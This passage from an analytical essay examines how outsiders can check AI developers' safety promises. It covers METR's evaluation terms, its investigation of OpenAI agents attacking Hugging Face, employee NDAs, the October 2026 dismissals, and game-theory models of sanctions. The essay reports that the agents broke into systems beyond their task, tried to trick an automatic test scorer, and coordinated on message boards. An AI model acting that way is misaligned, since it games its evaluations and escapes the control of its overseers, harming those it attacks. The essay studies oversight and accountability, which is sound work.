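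Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response.

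A company could also leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. METR calls this a silent exit. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether another company began the pilot and left. The option may have helped METR recruit companies that were nervous about what it would find. It also gave companies leverage, because one that disliked its private report could leave before the public saw any of it.

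The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR therefore put a redaction summary statement at the top of the report to tell readers whether anything important to its conclusions was missing. It stated that nothing was missing, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Otherwise it would have issued what it calls a "qualified" statement, a term accountants use for an audit opinion with reservations.

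When a company withholds something METR considers important, METR can still tell customers that something is missing by qualifying its redaction summary statement. In the earlier model of deterrence, this raises the disclosure probability *r* a little. Customers would not know what was missing, and with four companies in one report they might not know which company withheld it. They also have to trust METR's judgment of what is important. METR says that companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, but it did not think these removals warranted a qualified statement.

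METR chose to leave some things out. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, which is ordinary editorial caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This is worse for the public, because customers, investors and recruits punish a company mainly by choosing another one, and they have no reason to switch if they learn only that agents at all four companies pose some risk.

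METR did not need company approval for this industry-wide report, which it called a meaningful improvement over its previous arrangements. The change applied only to this report, however, and the following month METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It later announced that METR would carry out a "third-party assessment" of the models' behaviour, as The Decoder reported. On 28 July METR published its ideas about how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI.

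Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They planned to stay only from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreement allowed them to answer seven questions:

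1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked METR to add the question about the test. It also set the period, from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the software involved, to 13 July, when it said the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. METR could not verify the first date. Nearly all the records it read came from 7 July or later, which is probably why *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Forlini and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

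Under the agreement, METR could not investigate the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or attacks on targets other than Hugging Face. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreement also omitted three topics from METR's proposal of 28 July: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

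The permitted questions are mostly about what the agents did, while many of the forbidden ones are about what OpenAI did. Someone deciding whether to punish OpenAI for poor safeguards would want answers to the forbidden questions. METR and Redwood later provided some of the missing information in their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which they published in October.

OpenAI gave the investigators generous access within the agreed scope. It first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied many more, for a total of about 1,300. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI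 researchers.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR warned that these agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident, so they were investigating the attack with a model that had taken part in it.

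OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote in its redaction summary statement that, apart from what it noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but it had reported no such changes of tone for GPT-5.6 Sol.

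Readers disagreed about whether this counted as an independent investigation. Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period, had agreed the questions in advance, could redact material and could decline to invite METR next time. Some thought METR should have refused to take part on these terms. METR and Greenblatt, who took no payment for the work, called the exercise an excellent precedent and stressed how much OpenAI had shared.

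METR's investigators reached their own conclusions, and these changed the public account of the attack. The Decoder had reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, while METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI had the final say over what METR could investigate, so METR's report is much better evidence about the agents than about the company. METR's report is also not an endorsement of OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication.

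### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Access | Right to redact | Right to block | What the public is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model evaluations | Unreleased models, reasoning, written assurances | Yes, through approval of the text | Yes, for conclusions that rest on non-public information | That METR signed an NDA and needed OpenAI's approval |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Non-public evidence, including unredacted reports | Anthropic redacts its own report | None evident; METR published an adverse conclusion | In some reviews, whether METR finds the redactions justified |
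| Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models, reasoning, facts about internal use and monitoring | Yes, for a company's own non-public information | No, but a company could leave silently | Redaction summary statement, but no notice of exits |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, message board records, interviews | Yes, for anything non-public except scope and terms | No separate right, but nearly all the evidence was non-public | Scope, terms and redaction summary statement |

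The right to redact and the right to block are harder to separate than the table suggests. A company that can remove every non-public fact from a report can leave the report's conclusions without support. The redaction summary statement is the main defence against this, because METR can at least use it to warn readers that something important is missing.

### Why METR's staff say so little

METR also has its own rules against informal leaks. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know who developed it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and call its maker "the playful-panda lab," even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

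METR warns staff against confirming that it does *not* have access to something. Suppose a journalist regularly asks a METR employee whether METR is testing a company's next model. If the employee says no whenever METR isn't testing it and declines to comment the rest of the time, the journalist can read each refusal as a yes. To keep the secret, the employee has to decline every time. For similar reasons, METR also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside knowledge.

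METR staff must also base any comments about developers on public information. They may say that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but except in official communications, they should not say that no company has a model close to a given level of ability. A researcher who learned something worrying during an evaluation therefore could not hint at it in an interview. METR could disclose it only in an official report, under whatever terms it had agreed to.

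These rules make METR easier to trust with secrets, and developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Because of the rules, outsiders should also infer very little from silence by METR's staff.

### Who pays, and what future access is worth

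METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete with those developers for staff. In August 2026 METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

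Developers give METR free use of their models. METR used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of what it had just raised. It could probably manage without this free use, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models and internal records elsewhere.

In the Hugging Face report, METR said it had been aware that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, it also acknowledged that the need for good relationships was one reason it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions.

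The reasoning resembles the developer's own choice in the earlier model. Let *a* be the value of one period of access and *q* the probability that publishing a finding ends that access for good. With discount factor *d*, publishing has an expected cost of

*q* · *d* · *a* / (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, the loss from publishing is 2.7*a*, so such an evaluator publishes a finding only if doing so is worth more than 2.7 periods of access. It would still report a disaster, but it might keep quiet about many smaller lapses. Even an unselfish evaluator might do this, since *a* may consist entirely of the good it expects to do with future access. Outsiders then can't distinguish a developer with no minor lapses from one whose minor lapses the evaluator didn't report.

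An evaluator that works with several developers has more freedom to criticise one of them. If it works with four equally valuable developers and only the one it criticises would end the relationship, its loss falls to a quarter, or about 0.7*a*. This helps only if the other developers keep working with it, and METR's worry about discouraging developers in general suggests that they might not.

So far, evaluators seem to have suffered little for criticizing developers. Anthropic invited METR back after the adverse review of May 2026, and OpenAI opened its monitoring to METR and Redwood around the time of the Hugging Face report or soon after. But METR does not appear to have publicly accused a partner of breaking a safety promise, so nobody knows how much doing so would hurt it. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that METR decided not to publish.

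### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies promised to hire independent auditors, could make outside checks more common. Because it is voluntary, its effect will depend heavily on the contracts the companies write.

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, so a company could not hire it on ordinary commercial terms. An auditor that charged a fee would depend on the developer for income as well as access. This would make *a* larger in the formula above, and the auditor would need a stronger reason to publish anything that might lead the developer to drop it.

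No company appears to have published a contract with an auditor under the accord, and METR's list of its work up to 5 November 2026 mentions no such audit. METR has separately proposed that developers let it examine their internal incidents, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether their internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

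Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they check, but American securities rules require listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion and announce when the auditor resigns or is dismissed. Developers could write both requirements into their contracts with AI auditors without waiting for a new law.

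## What employees see and what keeps them quiet

A developer decides what to show government testers and outside evaluators, but it cannot avoid showing a great deal to its own staff, who train the models, run the safety tests and read the logs. Employees therefore hold much of the private evidence about whether a developer keeps its promises, but they also have the most to lose by passing it on.

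### What employees can observe

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, often to write their own code. METR examined this internal use for its Frontier Risk Report, but only for one short period. Employees work with the models every day, so they can notice if the company gives a model wide access to its systems before anyone has finished testing it.

Employees can also notice when a company skips a required safety approval. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Outsiders learned of this only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied it and then confirmed it. An evaluator with full access to GPT-4 could not have found this out,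 because skipping the approval did not change the model.

Overruled objections are even harder to see from outside. The New York Times reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI in which House Democrats repeated this account and complained that the company had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. OpenAI's chief scientist had explained the lack of monitoring by saying the company underestimated the model, which is a weaker excuse if staff had already pointed out the gap.

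Some staff also learn of incidents long before the public does. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

Employees can be wrong. An engineer who finds a safeguard switched off may not know that another team has replaced it with a better one, and someone who lost an argument about testing may remember the decision as reckless.

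### How the restraints work

Nearly everyone at a frontier developer signs an NDA on joining. It usually still applies after they leave, and an employee who breaks it risks a lawsuit. NDAs cover 57% of American workers, and 88% of firms use them for at least some staff, according to figures cited in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022).

NDAs often define confidential information very broadly. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) quotes an online template that includes any non-public information whose disclosure could be expected to hurt the company's business. Evidence of a broken safety promise would clearly qualify. The law overrides an NDA in some cases, particularly for reports to the authorities, but an employee has to know this and may need to pay a lawyer to be sure. The Federation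 of American Scientists notes that companies have used NDAs to stop employees from reporting illegal conduct to regulators, even where the law forbids this use.

A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids criticism even when the critic uses only public information. A former employee who signed one could breach it by writing that a published safety framework was weak. Companies mostly ask for these agreements when someone leaves, as part of a severance deal or settlement. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company because of an agreement she had signed when she left in 2017.

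Many AI researchers have more to fear from losing equity than from a lawsuit, since shares can make up most of their wealth. Shares normally vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually and lose the unvested part if they leave early. That is an ordinary incentive to stay, but a contract may also let the company cancel vested shares, which the employee has already earned. A private company can also exclude a critic from share sales. Staff can usually sell only when the company organises a sale, so exclusion can make the critic's shares worthless in practice for years. This is less effective once a company is listed, as Anthropic now is, because former staff can sell on the stock market after any initial waiting period.

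Dismissal threatens only current employees. Most American employers can fire someone without giving a reason, although the law forbids firing for certain reasons, including some kinds of retaliation. A dismissed employee loses future pay and unvested shares. Foreign staff on the common H-1B visa have only about 60 days to find a new sponsor before they may have to leave the country.

The loss of professional standing can last longest. A handful of developers, a few evaluators and some government institutes employ most of the people who do this work, and they all need staff who can keep secrets. Even METR, which might sympathise with a leaker's motives, could hardly give that person access to a developer's unreleased model. Some people still find new roles. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded a research nonprofit, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had fired, started an investment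 fund. But both were already well connected, and it is much harder to find people whose careers quietly ended.

These restraints leave employees few chances to speak freely. The company can fire them for speaking while they work there, and when they leave, it can offer them money for promising to stay silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement stood to lose their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

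Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its models approached human-level abilities. He refused to sign the agreement, expecting to lose equity that by his account made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. He then wrote online that he had given up the money to remain free to criticise the company, which was one of the first public clues that the agreements existed.

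Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms on 17 May, in the same week that the leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling very powerful AI resigned. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should never have been in the documents and he had not known about it. Piper then obtained company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause. But the threat was clearly not confined to one form. Other documents showed that OpenAI had given some leavers only seven days to sign and had warned that those who refused might be unable to sell their shares.

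About a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It also released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. It is unclear how many people remained bound by these mutual agreements.

OpenAI's threat worked even though the company never carried it out. Former employees knew the terms but could not discuss them, so each had to decide alone whether to risk losing a large amount of money. Once the terms were public, OpenAI would have lost the trust of current staff and recruits by keeping them, and it backed down within days. But the terms became public partly because one person was willing to lose most of his savings, and a safety promise is not very secure if only people willing to do that can enforce it.

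Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing them from its standard contracts and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* explains. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked developers to accept four principles:

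1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

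The fourth principle is much more demanding than the others. It would leave employees to judge whether the internal process had worked, and a company might reasonably fear that anyone who lost an argument would conclude that the process had failed. However, the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

Platformer criticised the letter for giving few details about what the signatories had seen. That made it hard for outsiders to judge how bad things were at OpenAI, but confidentiality was what the signatories were complaining about. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous. The company had promised about two weeks earlier to leave vested equity alone, but they could still lose their jobs.

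### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its own inquiry. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations, and that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. In a longer statement on 9 October, the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond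 what the three had disclosed. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying it does not fire anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also praised the three for their work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information each of them mishandled, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees. Nolan writes that, according to Bloomberg, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a serious reason to worry, since an attacker could use such details.

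The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to the press and said that they had never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter explained that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
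- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two co-authors, adds that she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

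Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR more than the company has authorised, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The main question is what the three shared and whether anyone had approved it, but little evidence about this is public. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation. People who care about privacy often use this setting, but it can also hide a leak. If the messages are gone, both sides may be unable to show whether the researchers broke a rule.

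OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report on the attack, so a careless remark to METR during that work would not necessarily have reached the public, including rivals and customers. Private chats might not have had the same protection.

The researchers received public sympathy, but they have less support in law. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

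The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or sharply cutting outside auditors' access. OpenAI answered that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for its response. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

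Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. OpenAI did not publish the exact rule that the three broke, so their colleagues do not know what to avoid, and the safest course is to say very little to anyone outside the company. The researchers wrote that talk about their firing, inside and outside the company, was already making staff afraid to speak.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten employees know of a breach, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting the evidence to someone who can punish it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

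1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In the basic example of a developer deciding whether to break a promise, the disclosure probability *r* had to be about 0.17 to deter the breach, so ten rather timid employees are enough. But if a dismissal frightens them all, and each one's chance of disclosing falls to 1%, *r* drops to about 0.10 and the developer gains by breaking the promise. The developer can get a similar result by telling fewer people. If only three employees know, each with a 5% chance of disclosing, *r* is about 0.14. Real employees do not act independently, and some may stay quiet because they expect a colleague to speak, so ten witnesses may deter less than the formula suggests.

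Before OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says that he received an official warning for this, and that when OpenAI later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was not just getting another warning. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, takes the account as a sign that OpenAI treated raising concerns as a threat. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal and said it fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the sensitive parts first and that sharing such documents for feedback was normal at the time.

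### How much NDAs suppress

Nobody has measured how much information AI companies' contracts keep from the public. The best evidence comes from Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, who studied American workers in general. Three states passed laws in 2018 and 2019 that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019 and also covered existing agreements. New Jersey's took effect in March 2019 and had a narrower list of offences, and Illinois' took effect in January 2020. All three laws left trade secrets protected.

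The researchers looked at reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They measured how ratings changed when a law took effect, whether they changed more in industries where NDAs are common, and whether that difference was larger than in states without such a law. These comparisons were meant to separate the laws' effect from that of other measures against harassment that the same states were passing. The share of workers with NDAs ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. The main estimate used about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

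A law lowered ratings by an estimated 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had an NDA, compared with an industry where none did. In an average industry, where about 60% of workers had one, the estimated fall was 0.16 stars (0.6 × 0.27), or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Reviewers wrote 8% more about the disadvantages of their workplace but no more about its advantages, and they became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title. Complaints to two federal agencies also rose.

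The final version, published in PNAS in 2026, reports that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ones. This suggests that NDAs had been making bad employers look better than they were, at the expense of the good employers they competed with. If AI works the same way, a developer that keeps its safety promises has a selfish reason to want employees at every developer, including its own, to be free to speak.

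However, these numbers are not enough to calculate the disclosure probability, because the researchers observed only the people who spoke and do not know how many stayed silent. In the 2022 version, the share of reviews that mentioned harassment rose by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 1.9%. If one reviewer in ten had experienced harassment, the chance of disclosure rose from about 19% to 23%. If one in three had, it rose from about 6% to 7%.

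There are other reasons to be careful about applying the study to AI companies. The laws concerned unlawful conduct, but breaking a voluntary safety promise may be legal. The researchers knew how common NDAs were in each industry, but not whether a particular reviewer had signed one. They also attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage, which peaked around the time the laws passed.

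The most important difference is probably anonymity. A Glassdoor reviewer may be one of thousands who could have complained about a bad manager, but if only six people know that a company skipped a test, it can easily find the one who talked. Those six may also have far more money at stake than the average reviewer. Changing the wording of NDAs might therefore have little effect at an AI company if staff still feared for their jobs and shares. On the other hand, Glassdoor's anonymity already gave reviewers some protection before the laws changed, so the study may understate how much NDAs suppress when people have to use their names.

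### Why companies need some secrecy

Developers have good reasons to make their staff keep secrets. A competitor that learned a new training method could copy it without paying for the research. Thieves or foreign governments that learned how a company stores its models might steal one and could then use it without any of the company's safeguards. Customers also expect the company to keep their conversations private.

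Secrecy can help safety, because staff may be more willing to admit a mistake, or to argue that a model is too dangerous to release, if they trust that their words will not appear in a newspaper. An employee who misunderstands what they have seen and goes public can also badly damage a company that has done nothing wrong.

None of this requires banning criticism based on public information or justifies hiding the terms of an exit agreement. Like a government tester, an employee can often report a breach without revealing technical details. The three state laws made a similar distinction, and workers shared more bad news even though trade secrets remained protected. The distinction is harder to make when the breach concerns security, because describing a missing protection may help someone exploit it.

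### Internal reporting channels

Companies often answer demands for more openness by pointing to their internal channels, which let employees report a problem without revealing secrets to outsiders. In 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns and set up a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of how developers compare. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies. Three of the four indicators under "governance and accountability" concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated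 people who reported problems. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate.

| Company | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, so the grades are only a rough guide to whistleblowing. A written policy is not enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no clear whistleblowing channel.

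A good internal channel is most useful when managers don't know about a problem, because a report lets them fix it, and much less useful when they know and have decided to go ahead. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reached executives, who overruled them. Aschenbrenner reached the board and, by his account, got a warning for it. Customers and investors learned nothing from the internal reports in either case.

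The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the October dismissals. The next edition of the institute's twice-yearly index will be the first that can take the dismissals into account.

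## Whether sanctions can be coordinated when nobody may speak

Customers, investors and others who could sanction a developer sometimes pick up private hints about its conduct. An investor might hear from a former engineer that the company skipped a test, or a large customer might notice that a safeguard seems weaker than advertised. If they cannot share what they know, each has to decide alone whether to act. This is especially hard when a sanction works only if several act together, because each has to guess what the others have seen and what they will do.

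Economists have proved that players who receive private signals can sustain cooperation in some repeated games but not in others. The proofs that cooperation is possible rely on assumptions about patience, signals and players, and few of these assumptions fit AI developers well.

### Two investors who cannot talk

Suppose two large investors could force a developer to change course by both refusing it new money. If only one refuses, the developer gets its money from the other, and the one that refused misses a good investment. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each gains as much from a joint refusal as it loses from refusing alone. Each investor then refuses only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to refuse.

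Each investor sees a private signal, which is bad with probability 0.9 if the developer breaks its promise and 0.02 if the developer keeps it (a false alarm). The two signals are independent given the developer's conduct, so someone who knows what the developer did can't use one investor's signal to better predict the other's. Both investors expect a breach in 5% of periods.

For an investor who sees a bad signal, the chance that there was really a breach is

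0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70,

and the chance that the other investor has seen a bad signal too is

0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.64.

This is more than 0.5, so if each expects the other to act on a bad signal, both will. A developer that breaks its promise then faces a joint refusal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the basic example of a developer's choice, a probability of 0.22 was enough to deter a breach.

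But suppose the threat works so well that the developer always complies, and both investors know this. Any bad signal must then be a false alarm, and the chance that the other investor has also had one is only 0.02. Each investor therefore expects to be alone in refusing, so neither refuses. The developer can work this out too, so the threat no longer deters it from a breach.

| How often the investors expect a breach | Chance that a bad signal means a breach | Chance that the other investor saw a bad signal too |
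|---|---|---|
| 20% of periods | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 2.6% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Never | 0 | 0.02 |

The investors are willing to act only if they expect a breach in at least 2.6% of periods. If a developer breaks its promises by mistake at least that often, the investors have reason to take bad signals seriously, and their willingness to act also deters deliberate breaches.

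A public signal avoids the problem. Suppose both investors read the same published report, which is as likely to be wrong as a private signal. Each knows the other has read it, so they can refuse together even if both are sure this report is a false alarm. That punishes an honest developer, but it keeps the threat of refusal credible.

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate if everyone has to take part. With breaches in 5% of periods, an investor who sees a bad signal estimates a 0.57 chance that two others also saw one, a 0.51 chance that three did and a 0.46 chance that four did. So a sanction that needs five investors fails. Even two investors with strong evidence may do nothing, because if each expects the other to stay in, each does best by staying in.

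### Knowledge that is not common knowledge

The collapse in the last row of the table is a simple version of an old result. *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (Matsushima, 1991) gives an example of a repeated game in which the only reasonable equilibrium without randomisation is for the players to act each time as if they would never meet again. This holds even if each player observes the others' actions almost perfectly, as long as their signals are independent. Greater accuracy doesn't help an investor who sees a bad signal but is certain that the developer complied. If the false alarm rate falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the chance that the other investor has also seen a bad signal falls to 0.001.

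Two players who monitor each other face the same difficulty. Aoyagi and colleagues explain that if your partner is certain to be cooperating, a bad signal about them is noise, and they do not know you have seen it. If you punish them, they will probably see a bad signal about you and punish you in return, so you do better to ignore it. Any equilibrium with some cooperation therefore has to involve randomising.

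Patience can make cooperation harder to sustain. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studied trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, under which players who start defecting never cooperate again. He showed that when players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives them little more than the lowest payoff that each can force on the other. A patient player has a lot to lose by ending a good relationship over one doubtful signal, so it is reluctant to start defecting. In AI, an investor who expects decades of profit from a developer might hesitate to sanction it for the same reason.

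Even parties that are certain of a breach may be unable to coordinate an immediate punishment. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, modelled two firms that agree to limit production. Each sees only its own price, which varies randomly within fixed limits. If a firm sees a price outside those limits, it knows that the other has cheated. But this is not common knowledge, so the two cannot switch to a punishment at once. The firm that detected the cheating raises its own output in the next period, which reveals what it knows and starts the punishment. If the random variation is small enough, the firms can cooperate whenever the discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, the same threshold as when each sees exactly what the other produces.

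Hard evidence, such as an internal document showing that a developer skipped a test, could work in a similar way, but someone has to act first. Kosenok's strategies make acting first worthwhile for the firm that detects the cheating, but the first investor to refuse may simply lose the deal.

OpenAI quickly backed down after a journalist published its exit agreements, which suggests that turning private knowledge into common knowledge can have a large effect. The case does not isolate that effect, because the article also informed many people who had not known about the agreements.

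Sanctions are also harder to sustain in very large groups, because one member's behaviour may barely change the signals that others see. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) found that under this condition, for a fixed level of patience, players behave in every period almost as they would in a one-off game. If thousands of customers agreed to boycott a developer, nobody would notice if one of them kept buying, so the others could not punish that customer.

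### Signals that are almost public

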